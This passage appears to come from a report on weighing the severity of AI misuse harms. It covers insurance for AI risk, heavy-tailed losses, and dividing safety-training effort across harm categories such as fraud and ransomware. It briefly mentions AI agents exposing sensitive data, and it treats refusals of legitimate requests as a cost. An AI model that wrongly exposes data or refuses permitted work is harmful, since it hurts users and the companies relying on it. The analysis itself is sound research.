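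The margin for uncertainty covers the possibility that the estimates are wrong. If the insurer thinks the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000, its expected loss is $200 million a year. It will probably add a margin to that, because nobody has enough data to show which figure is right.

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects about 100 claims, or $100 million, and pays an average of about $127 million in the worst 1% of years. But if all the companies use the same AI model, and the losses come from a flaw that affects them all once a century, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw affects them. This worry is realistic because Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of the market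 for the models that businesses build their AI products on.

Insurers protect themselves by limiting what they will pay. They cap the total for each policy, set lower caps for particular kinds of loss, and sometimes exclude losses that start with a failure in the underlying model. They also use clauses that combine related claims into one. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million limit per claim has a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million in total because all the lawsuits come from one breach.

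### Why past claims mislead when tails are heavy

The epidemic in the example has a single possible size. Real disasters vary, and for some kinds of harm the very largest events account for much of the average. Such harms have a heavy tail. A common way to describe one is a power law:

chance that a loss exceeds x = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α

A lower α means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million and α is 1.1, half of all events cost less than $1.9 million, but the average loss is α ÷ (α − 1) times the smallest, or $11 million. More than half of that average comes from the worst 0.1% of events, each costing over $534 million.

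A record of 100 past events has a 90% chance of containing none of these very large events. The expected average of a record without one is about $5 million, less than half the true figure. An insurer that based its premiums on that record would look profitable for years before learning that they were too low.

Fitting a power law to the record still leaves the average loss uncertain, because 100 events determine α only to within about 0.2 either way. At α = 1.3 the average loss is $4.3 million, and at 1.05 it is $21 million. At 1 or below, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of a loss, and it then depends on the assumed limit. With α at 0.8, a limit of $100 billion gives an average of $46 million, and a limit of $10 trillion gives $122 million. A team that suspects a heavy tail should report the average for several values of α and several maximum losses.

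Terrorism insurance before 2001 shows how past claims can mislead insurers. According to Trout, US insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars caused no significant reaction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger to O'Hare had presumably not grown that much in a few months. Insurers had discovered a risk they had been ignoring, and they had less capital left to cover it.

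### What AI insurance covers

AI insurance is at an early stage. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies that don't mention AI. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, as saying most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies.

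Specialist policies do exist. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL among the companies that cover failures such as poor model performance, false outputs and intellectual property infringement. Testudo launched a policy in January 2026 for larger businesses that use generative AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Trout and colleagues put the limits on standalone policies at up to $50 million.

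Cyber insurance is a much larger market, worth nearly $15 billion in 2025 by Munich Re's estimate. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. If an attacker uses AI to break into a company, a normal cyber policy will usually still pay. Coverage is less clear when a company's own AI agent exposes sensitive data using access the company gave it, with no outside attacker.

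General liability insurers, who cover businesses against claims from other people, are pulling back from covering AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages, and that regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. The insurer Berkley has gone further by adding what Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan call "Absolute AI Exclusions" to several types of professional and management liability policy. These remove cover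 for any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI.

Companies that build the largest models have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025, Insurance Journal relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One source put the figure much lower, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that the market lacked "enough capacity for (model) providers", according to PYMNTS.

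Hardly any prices for AI liability insurance have been published. The website AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026* gives a range of $15,000 to $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, but the page is unsigned and doesn't explain where the range comes from. Trout writes that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If both figures are right, insurers expect to pay between $6,000 and $27,000 a year in claims on such a policy. That average covers all the risks in the policy together, so it can't be used to tell whether fraud or a data breach is worse.

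Published loss models don't yet fill this gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) links an agent's observed behaviour and the setting in which a customer uses it to the losses an insurer might have to pay. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates an insurer that sets premiums from average losses and losses under stress. These models concern businesses whose own AI systems go wrong. But a developer ranking kinds of misuse needs to know what criminals do with AI, which Trout and colleagues concede insurers will always struggle to price.

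### What prices reveal about relative severity

There is some evidence that insurers can estimate rare disasters well. The US government's 1975 study of reactor accidents, described in the previous section, estimated one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1981 analysis of nuclear insurance premiums, which implied that insurers expected one per 400. In 1992, researchers looked back at actual accidents and found the insurers' figure more accurate.

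This success may not carry over to epidemics. With 100 reactors running, a rate of one accident in 400 reactor-years means one every four years on average, so insurers would soon learn whether the estimate was roughly right. Checking a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic would take centuries. Nuclear insurers also inspect each site, but nobody can inspect the people who might want to start an epidemic.

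Trout also argues that insurers have priced major cyberattacks fairly well. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. But Trout acknowledges that this profitability depends partly on exclusions and limits for catastrophes. An insurer that caps its losses can profit without knowing how bad an uncapped loss would be.

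Policy limits can reverse a ranking. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. An insurer that covered the example epidemic up to that limit would expect to pay 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. It would still expect to pay $100 million a year for the scams if it covered every victim. The scams would therefore appear five times as bad, although the expected harm is equal. With a limit of $300 million, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, the expected payment for the epidemic would be only $300,000 a year.

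An insurer's refusal to cover a harm may be a sign that losses are correlated or hard to estimate, but it doesn't measure the harm's severity. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the new exclusions partly to fear of losses that hit many customers at once. The exclusions also apply to small, ordinary claims, because insurers have too little data to separate them out. A team can reasonably respond to an exclusion by modeling the tail of that harm more carefully.

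Prices would be most useful if one insurer quoted for two harms with the same limit, customer and terms. The ratio of the quotes would then be some evidence of the ratio of expected claims, though the insurer might still charge more for whichever harm it understood less.

### Why insured loss differs from social harm

Even a perfectly accurate premium would measure what an insurer expects to pay, which can be far less than what people suffer. In a hypothetical cyberattack that disrupts companies and hospitals, insurers pay $1 billion in total, including $200 million to the families of 200 people who died.

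| Part of the harm | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers' payments, apart from those for deaths | $0.8bn |
| Damage above policy limits | $2.0bn |
| Damage to people and companies without insurance | $3.0bn |
| 200 deaths at $13.7 million each | $2.7bn |
| Total | $8.5bn |

The social harm is more than eight times the insured loss, and that multiple will differ between types of harm. A pensioner who loses savings to a scammer usually has no insurance against the loss, so insurers' records would include almost none of the harm. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, insurers paid about 40% of the estimated $80 billion in total damage.

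Deaths are a particular problem because the US Department of Transportation uses one value for every death, while lawsuit payments depend on who died and who is responsible. Trout and colleagues expect that lawsuits over AI-related deaths could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the victims were young and the companies are rich. The family might receive much less for a similar death caused by a small company.

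Estimates outside the courts can also undervalue deaths. Trout and colleagues cite figures for the 2001 attacks of $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property, in today's money. The first figure is about $5 million for each of the almost 3,000 people who died. If each death were valued at $13.7 million, the deaths would count for about as much as the property instead of a third as much.

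Some harms lead to no claims. Trout notes that courts struggle with harm that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear cause. Nobody can sue for a general decline in trust in the news, and human extinction would leave no one to make a claim.

Liability can also overstate harm. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfake and copyright cases stand out. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors, which Econofact puts at $1.5 billion, is far larger than any likely payment over a single death. Much of a copyright payment transfers money between parties, so its size may be a poor measure of the damage to society. A court ruling can also suddenly raise insured losses without anyone suffering more harm.

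A developer can still use insurance records for the part of a harm that the records measure well, such as the cost to businesses of interrupted work. It then has to add estimates for uninsured victims and losses above policy limits, replace payments for deaths with a single public value per death, and subtract payments that only transfer money.

### Mandatory cover and state backing

Several proposals would extend insurance to disasters that private insurers now exclude. Trout wants governments to require the largest AI developers to carry insurance for a few specified kinds of catastrophe. Developers could meet the requirement through a mutual, an insurer they own together, but not through a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive. Trout argues that a mutual would give each developer a financial reason to check on the others, since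 they would all pay for any one company's disaster.

If insurance is voluntary, the companies that expect to need it buy it first, which raises the price and drives safer companies away. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that mandatory insurance would prevent this and keep premiums down by spreading the risk more widely.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. They suggest catastrophe bonds as one extra source of money. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. But the bonds are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

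One proposed model for the largest disasters is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for US nuclear power. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. If the same limits applied to a $100 billion epidemic, the government would pay about $86 billion, so the government's estimate of the risk would matter far more than the private insurers'.

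Trout, developing an idea from *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the government charge each developer a risk-based premium for this protection and spend the money on safety and on managing disruption from AI. The premium would work like a tax on dangerous models and could reflect harm that no private insurer would pay for. Free or underpriced protection would encourage risk-taking, because developers would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses.

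These schemes could eventually give safety teams better severity estimates. A mutual could pool its members' confidential incident reports, and Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of how much models help with weapons or hacking. But there are few developers and no past claims for the worst disasters, so the first premiums would have to come from the same expert judgements and scenario models that developers already use. Those premiums would therefore not be independent confirmation of a team's own model.

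## Dividing effort between harms, and whether equal safety is the right goal

Once a team has severity weights, however rough, it has to decide what it wants to achieve with them. Making a model equally safe in every category usually doesn't minimize harm, even though it sounds fair. "Equally safe" can mean two different things, and this is true of both.

### Four possible goals

For each category, let H be the harm that the model would add in a year if it fulfilled every harmful request, and let f be its failure rate. Leaving out the baseline, which training can't change, the residual harm is H × f. A developer could then adopt any of these goals:

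| Goal | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Equal failure rates | f is the same in every category |
| Equal residual harm | H × f is the same in every category |
| Least total residual harm | The sum of H × f over all categories is as small as the budget allows |
| Minimum standard | f is below a set limit in every category, and the remaining effort goes where it reduces the sum most |

The formula assumes that the failure rate in tests also holds in real use and that all failures in a category are equally bad, but neither assumption is quite true. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers from "negligible" to "high" and found that models trained to keep their output safe failed less often and less seriously than models trained to refuse. Such training lowers H as well as f, but a goal stated only in failure rates doesn't count the reduction in H.

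### Working where the next week prevents most

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would add $100 million of fraud and $1,000 million of ransomware damage a year if it fulfilled every request. The team has ten weeks, and each week of work on a category halves its failure rate. This is how much harm each successive week would prevent, in millions of dollars:

| | 1st week | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
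|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 | 16 | 8 |
| Fraud | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To prevent as much harm as possible, the team picks the ten largest numbers, which means seven weeks on ransomware and three on fraud. If it can divide its weeks, the best split is 6.7 and 3.3, which leaves $20 million of harm. At that point, another hour would prevent the same amount in either category. If it didn't, the team could do better by moving an hour from one to the other. The general rule for least total harm is therefore:

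H × (fall in f from the next hour of work) is the same in every category that gets any work

Economists would call this equalising marginal benefits. In a paper for the research institute RTI, Drozd proposes the same criterion for dividing US anti-terrorism grants between possible targets.

Equalizing the failure rates would take five weeks on each category. Both rates would fall to 3.1%, and $34 million of harm would remain, 74% more than the best split would leave.

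The best split in this example also equalises residual harm, at $9.9 million in each category, but only because the two categories are equally easy to improve. Each week of work halves the harm left in a category, so it removes more from the category with more left. Now suppose that halving the harm from fraud takes two weeks, perhaps because scam messages look so much like ordinary sales emails.

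| Goal | Weeks on fraud and ransomware | Failure rates | Residual harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal failure rates | 6.7 and 3.3 | 9.9% and 9.9% | $10m and $99m | $109m |
| Equal residual harm | 4.5 and 5.5 | 21% and 2.1% | $21m and $21m | $43m |
| Least total harm | 3.8 and 6.2 | 27% and 1.3% | $27m and $13m | $40m |

Under the best split, the two harms now differ in both failure rate and residual harm. Aiming for equal failure rates does especially badly, since the team then spends two-thirds of its time on the smaller harm only because it is harder to fix.

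Another common rule is to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues summarise ISO's advice this way, although ISO's own text is less specific. Here that would mean spending 0.9 weeks on fraud and 9.1 on ransomware. If the two categories were equally easy to improve, this would leave $55 million of harm, which is more than equal failure rates would leave. If fraud were harder to improve, it would leave $75 million. Under the proportional rule, effort keeps going into ransomware long after the easy gains there have gone.

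The rule for least total harm gives no time to a category that training can't improve, but that isn't a reason to accept the harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively mitigate might call for a different approach, such as restricting deployment.

### Over-refusal, spillover and other safeguards

Stricter training also leads to refusals of legitimate requests, and the team should subtract the losses to those users from the harm prevented. Suppose each week of work, in either category, leads to refusals that cost legitimate users $10 million. In the example where both categories are equally easy, the tenth week prevents only $8 million of harm, so the team should stop after nine weeks or spend the tenth making refusals more precise.

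The costs to legitimate users will usually differ, because requests for help with hacking often come from people doing ordinary security work. If a week on ransomware costs legitimate users $20 million and a week on fraud costs them $2 million, the sixth week on ransomware is no longer worthwhile, and the best plan is five weeks on each. This plan equalises the failure rates only because of the costs chosen. A team that can't estimate the cost of refusals in dollars can instead limit the number of extra refusals and favour work that prevents the most harm per legitimate request refused.

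Work on one category may also improve others. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of this. The researchers gave three small open-weight models pairs of similar prompts, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis and one for secretly growing tomatoes, and compared the models' internal activity. The difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts had a part common to all 11 categories they studied and a part specific to each category. They then added each category-specific part to a model's activity while it read harmless requests. For hate and adult content, this often made the model judge the requests harmful, but for malware and fraud it had little effect.

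The models may therefore recognise malware and fraud mostly through the signal that all categories share, in which case training on one might help with the other. Park and colleagues didn't train any models to test this, so a team would have to run every category's tests before and after working on one. Even modest spillover can change which category the team should work on next. With both residual harms at $9.9 million, another week on either category prevents about $5 million. If the week on ransomware also cuts fraud failures by a fifth, it prevents almost $7 million and becomes the better choice.

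Safeguards outside the model matter for the same reason. If a separate filter stops 90% of the ransomware requests that get past the model, the harm that training can still prevent falls from $1,000 million to $100 million, and the team should split its time equally. But if the same trick fools both the model and the filter, the filter stops fewer of those requests, and ransomware needs more than half the time. Some safeguards, such as banning the accounts of known criminals, protect against several harms. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses a similar choice between guarding individual sites and funding intelligence work that protects all of them. A developer should count the harm such a safeguard prevents in every category, or it will undervalue the safeguard.

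### Lessons from spending on saving lives

Health economists have found large differences in cost-effectiveness when nobody applies the rule for least total harm. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median medical intervention cost $19,000 per year of life saved, and the median control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million.

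Tengs and John Graham then looked at 185 of these interventions for which they had national figures. Tengs describes the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the think tank NCPA. The interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years.

The report also compares four ways of spending $210 million on a set of ten interventions.

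| Which interventions get money first | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Those that save the most life in total | 8,357 |
| The cheapest | 8,367 |
| Those that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Those with the lowest cost per year of life saved | 9,325 |

A developer can make the same mistakes by starting with the most severe harm, the easiest fix or the harm with the most victims. In this small set, though, the best rule saves only 4% more life than going by the number of people affected. How much careful allocation helps depends on how much the options differ.

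The larger result drew strong criticism. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that the US government never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs later said that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185, so it must have treated at least 59 of the 79 as at least partly in place. Tengs explained that experts consulted for the study had said measures that never became law might still be partly implemented. Heinzerling finds it implausible that companies would have spent so much voluntarily, and concludes that the study reallocated money that nobody was spending.

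A safety team can make this error too. If it plans to move four weeks of work from gore to biological weapons, it should check that people are actually spending four weeks on gore and that they could do the other work. Heinzerling also objects that the study ignored every benefit except lives saved that could be counted. A safety team that used the same approach would cut work on self-harm or harassment because nobody had quantified the distress.

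### The case for equal failure rates

Uncertainty about the weights is a reason to move towards equal failure rates, but it justifies fully equal rates only if the team can't tell which harm is larger. In the example where both categories are equally easy to improve, suppose the team knows that one harm is $100 million and the other $1,000 million, but thinks each category is equally likely to be the larger. The best plan is then five weeks on each. If the team is instead 90% confident that ransomware is larger, the best plan is 6.1 weeks on ransomware and 3.9 on fraud, which leaves an expected $26 million of harm instead of the $34 million under equal rates.

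Choosing equal failure rates doesn't avoid weighting the harms either, because the choice itself implies weights. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes the same point about any choice between charities. In the example where fraud is harder to improve, equal failure rates would minimise total harm only if fraud were twice as harmful as ransomware, but the team estimates that it is a tenth as harmful.

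A better argument for equal safety is that it protects people whose suffering the weights leave out. Under the plan with the least total harm, the model still fulfills 27% of harmful requests about fraud. If the estimate of fraud's harm omits the shame and depression that follow it, victims suffer because of the team's poor data, and they probably had no say in the weights.

A team can achieve equal safety by making some people less safe and no one safer. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) raises this "levelling down" objection against methods that force a model to perform equally well for different groups. In the example, the team could equalise the failure rates without any extra work by letting the ransomware rate rise from 1.3% to 27%. More people would suffer from ransomware, and no fraud victim would be better off. Defenders of equality can reply that they only want to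 equalise by improving safety in the worst category. But then their aim is to protect that category, and a minimum standard does so directly.

Equal rates across harm categories also don't give each person equal protection, because one person can be harmed in several categories. The same pensioner could lose money to a scammer and then miss an operation because of ransomware at a hospital. And because each category has its own set of test requests, the rates may be equal only because the tests differ in difficulty.

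Equal safety is easy to audit. An outsider can check whether two failure rates match, whereas a company could quietly adjust its weights until they justified whatever it wanted to do. But weights can also be simple and public. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing whether models treat people fairly, counts results in "severe" areas of use three times, "moderate" areas twice and "mild" areas once. It classes an ordinary chatbot as mild and one designed for mental health support as severe.

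Even crude weights like these can be much better than none. Suppose a team weighted ransomware to fraud at 3 to 1 when the true ratio was 10 to 1. In the example where both are equally easy to improve, the team would leave $23 million of harm, which is $3 million more than with perfect weights and $11 million less than with equal failure rates.

### When attackers switch to the weakest category

So far, the examples have assumed that people who want to commit fraud will keep trying fraud. If they can switch, work to prevent one kind of harm may just lead to more of another. Research on terrorism provides some evidence of this. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews research on crime, describes a meta-analysis which found that increases in airport security led to about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations, per unit of time. Most of the data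 are from 1968 to 1988, so the number itself is of little use today.

Researchers study this problem with security games. As *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains, the defender decides how to protect a set of targets, and the attacker observes that choice before picking one. More protection for a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two may value targets differently, for instance because the attacker cares about propaganda or the cost of mounting an attack.

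*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) includes a case with two targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from an unguarded target and nothing from a guarded one. If the guard spends less than half the time at one target, the attacker goes there, so the attacker is indifferent only when the guard divides the time equally. Equal protection makes sense here because both targets are worth the same to the attacker.

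Change the example so that the second target is worth 3. If the guard spends a share w of the time at the first target and the rest at the second, the attacker expects to gain:

first target: 1 × (1 − w)  second target: 3 × w

The attacker's expected gain is 0.75 from either target when w is a quarter, because the first target is then unguarded 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. So if an attacker can switch targets, that is a reason to equalise the expected gain from each, which requires unequal failure rates whenever the targets differ in value.

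Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Cost of Equity in Homeland Security Resource Allocation*, calculated the best way to divide a $675 million defence budget among 47 US urban areas. They assumed that the attacker chooses whichever area offers the greatest expected loss. In the best division, only six areas receive money, and an attack on any of the six would cause an expected loss of $20.8 million. New York gets $299 million, which cuts an attack's chance of success to 5%. Los Angeles gets $49 million, and an attack there would still succeed 61% of the time.

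They then reserved part of the budget for equal shares, as US grant programmes did. Reserving 20% raised the expected loss to $26.5 million, and reserving 40% raised it to $34.1 million. Dividing everything equally gives each area about $14 million, and by Shan and Zhuang's formula the expected loss is then $358 million, 17 times the minimum. (Elsewhere the paper gives $310 million for the same case.)

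Suppose one group of criminals could commit either fraud or ransomware attacks, their profits are proportional to the damage, and they all choose whichever pays better. The yearly harm is then the larger of the two residual harms instead of their sum. When the failure rate for fraud is harder to reduce, equal failure rates would leave $99 million in harm, since everyone would choose ransomware. The plan that was best when criminals couldn't switch would leave $27 million, and equal residual harm would leave $21 million. Profits may not be proportional to damage, since a ransomware attack can cost a hospital far more than the criminals earn from it. In that case, the developer has to equalise the criminals' profits instead of the residual harms.

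Attackers also won't split neatly between two equally attractive options. Shan and Zhuang note that if attacker and defender value targets differently, a tiny change in defence can move every attack to another target and make the defender's loss jump. A developer should therefore make the more damaging crime slightly less profitable than the alternative, so that anyone who switches does less harm.

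How much of this applies depends on who causes the harm. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that the best policy against risks governed by chance is to concentrate resources where they have the most impact, while against a strategic opponent it is better to spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy allocates resources in proportion to risk, which is the common practice. A terrorist who can't get a chatbot's help with a virus might ask about chemical weapons instead, but someone having suicidal thoughts won't turn to ransomware because the chatbot handles self-harm well. So a team could equalise expected gains within groups of harms that the same people might switch between, and apply the rule for least total harm to everything else.

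### A minimum standard for every category

Safety regulators already combine a limit on risk with a calculation of costs and benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes an "equity-based" criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. A risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes a three-part scheme. Risks in the middle region, below that limit, are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and risks below that region are broadly acceptable.

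A developer could similarly set a maximum failure rate for every category, then divide the remaining effort to minimize total harm. If fraud is the harder category to improve, how much total harm the limit adds depends heavily on how strict it is.

| Maximum failure rate | Fraud | Ransomware | Total residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 1.3% | $40m |
| 20% | 20% | 2.4% | $44m |
| 15% | 15% | 4.3% | $58m |
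| 10% | 10% | 9.8% | $108m |

A limit of 20% protects fraud victims from the worst neglect and adds $4 million to total harm. A limit of 10% is almost the same as equal failure rates and adds nearly as much harm. Shan and Zhuang found the same pattern, with total harm rising faster as they reserved more of the budget for equality. A modest limit is therefore worth the extra harm as protection against badly wrong weights, but it needs test requests of comparable difficulty in each category, or the team could meet it by writing easier tests.

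### Where values change the answer

Even with perfect forecasts, people would disagree about some of the weights. For example, they would disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh a few terrible ones. If a million people each lose $100 to scams, the total loss is $100 million, which equals about seven deaths at the US value of $13.7 million per death. By that measure, a developer should prevent the scams even if that means failing to prevent six deaths, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is right.

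One argument for adding up the losses is that individuals make similar trade-offs for themselves. Spread over a million people, seven deaths are a risk of about 7 in a million each, and the US value implies that a typical person would accept that risk to save $100. But this argument works only if the same people face both harms. If the deaths would all be among teenagers in crisis who never stood to lose $100, the teenagers gain nothing by accepting the risk, and none of the million people who would lose $100 has a complaint nearly as serious as theirs.

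A compromise is to weigh harms against each other only if they are serious for each victim, so that losing a home can be weighed against a death but losing $100 can't. Any threshold for seriousness will be somewhat arbitrary, because losing $5,000 is an annoyance to one person and ruin to another. A team can at least recalculate its weights without the smallest losses and see whether the ranking changes.

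People also disagree about whether a disaster should count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many events. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, but considered higher values appropriate for risks that people are especially averse to. There are good reasons to fear disasters more. An epidemic that kills a million people could overwhelm hospitals, topple governments and cause harm for decades.

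Someone who dies in a disaster loses no more than someone who dies alone, and giving disaster deaths extra weight can lead a team to prevent fewer expected deaths overall. Suppose one safeguard would prevent 100 separate deaths a year, and another would remove a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, which is also 100 expected deaths. A team that counts disaster deaths double would still choose the epidemic safeguard if it prevented only 51 expected deaths, accepting 49 more expected deaths a year. It seems better to include the wider damage from a disaster in the severity estimate, where others can check it. If a team also adds an extra factor for catastrophe, it should explain what the factor represents, because it may be counting the same damage twice. Expected shortfall, which insurers use to measure losses in the worst years, shows how large the disasters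 are but not how much extra weight to give them.

A survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues supports protecting people who can't protect themselves. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. HSE gives the example of the British government, which introduced licensing for adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, even though the historical risk of death was low. HSE attributes this to an expectation that organisations working with young people will take very great care.

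Some would object that a stranger's death is equally bad at 15 or 50, and that giving one group extra weight means less protection for another. Part of this disagreement disappears if the severity estimate already accounts for victims' savings and the years of life they lose, because harm to poorer and younger victims is then rated as more severe. People may still disagree about whether a child or someone in crisis has a special claim to protection. Many people think so, and a developer that agrees should state the extra weight openly. A strict policy can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, for instance if a chatbot refuses to talk to a teenager about suicidal thoughts.

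For some harms, many people reject any trade-off. Almost nobody would accept a model that produced sexual material about children in exchange for better protection against fraud. The company would itself be creating abusive material, which is a crime in most countries, and a ban would affect hardly any legitimate users. A ban also helps the team resist arguments for exceptions when it is under commercial pressure.

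Prohibiting a kind of harm can't mean giving its prevention infinite weight. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 7.8% of the time on sexual content involving minors. If each week of work halves that rate, the rate never reaches zero, so a developer that gave this harm infinite weight would spend every week of every release on it and have no time left for self-harm or epidemics. A workable prohibition has two parts. The written policy allows no exceptions for any user or purpose, and the developer doesn't release a model whose failure rate is above a very low limit. Any limit above zero is still a trade-off, as strict opponents of trade-offs will object, but the only way to guarantee zero failures is not to release the model.

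### Testing a plan against tenfold errors

Except for prohibitions, all these value disputes change the size of a weight, so a team can test them the same way it tests factual errors. It multiplies one category's weight by ten, then compares the harm its current plan would leave with the harm left by the best plan for the new weights. It does the same with the original weight divided by ten, and repeats both tests for every category.

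In the example where safety is equally easy to improve for fraud and ransomware, the plan to test is 3.3 weeks on fraud and 6.7 weeks on ransomware.

| True harm from fraud and ransomware | Left by the plan | Left by equal failure rates | Left by the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m and $1,000m, as estimated | $20m | $34m | $20m |
| $1,000m and $1,000m | $109m | $63m | $63m |
| $10m and $1,000m | $11m | $32m | $6m |
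| $100m and $10,000m | $109m | $316m | $63m |
| $100m and $100m | $11m | $6m | $6m |

In all four tests, the plan leaves about 74% more harm than the best one. Equal failure rates can leave five times as much harm as the best plan, and in these tests they leave less than the first plan only when the two harms turn out to be the same size. The first plan does worse if one weight is too high and the other too low. If fraud causes $1,000 million and ransomware $100 million, it leaves $100 million, compared with $34 million under equal failure rates and $20 million under the best plan. A team should therefore also test errors in both weights at once, especially if one person or method produced both estimates.

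The best plans in these four tests all spend at least 1.7 weeks on fraud and at least five on ransomware. The team can start that work immediately, because a tenfold error in either weight wouldn't change those minimums. Only the other 3.3 weeks depend on the weights, and the team can look for better evidence before it has to divide those weeks.

A tenfold error in the weights moves only 1.7 of the ten weeks because each extra week achieves less than the one before. If every week instead removed ten percentage points from a category's failure rate, the team should spend all ten weeks on the larger harm, and a big enough error in the weights would put all ten into the wrong one. A team should check which pattern better fits its past training rounds.

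In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that changing the value of a life within a broad range usually didn't change which policies were worthwhile, because the programmes differed so much in cost per life saved. An AI developer can't rely on this as much. All 57 programmes saved lives, so one uncertain value applied to all of them, but the weights for fraud, self-harm and epidemics can each be wrong in a different direction.

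## Putting severity into training and testing

A plan for dividing effort matters only if it changes how developers train and test models. Developers already rank harms in both, but for the worst harms they mostly use tiers rather than numerical weights.

### How the largest developers rank harms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only the most extreme harms. OpenAI tracks a capability if the resulting harm would meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible and meet OpenAI's definition of severe, given earlier, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, people must feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Ordinary fraud would probably fail the last two criteria, since scams were already common in 2021 and banks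 can refund some victims.

OpenAI currently sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

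Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. One weapons threshold covers known chemical and biological agents, and a higher one covers novel agents that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

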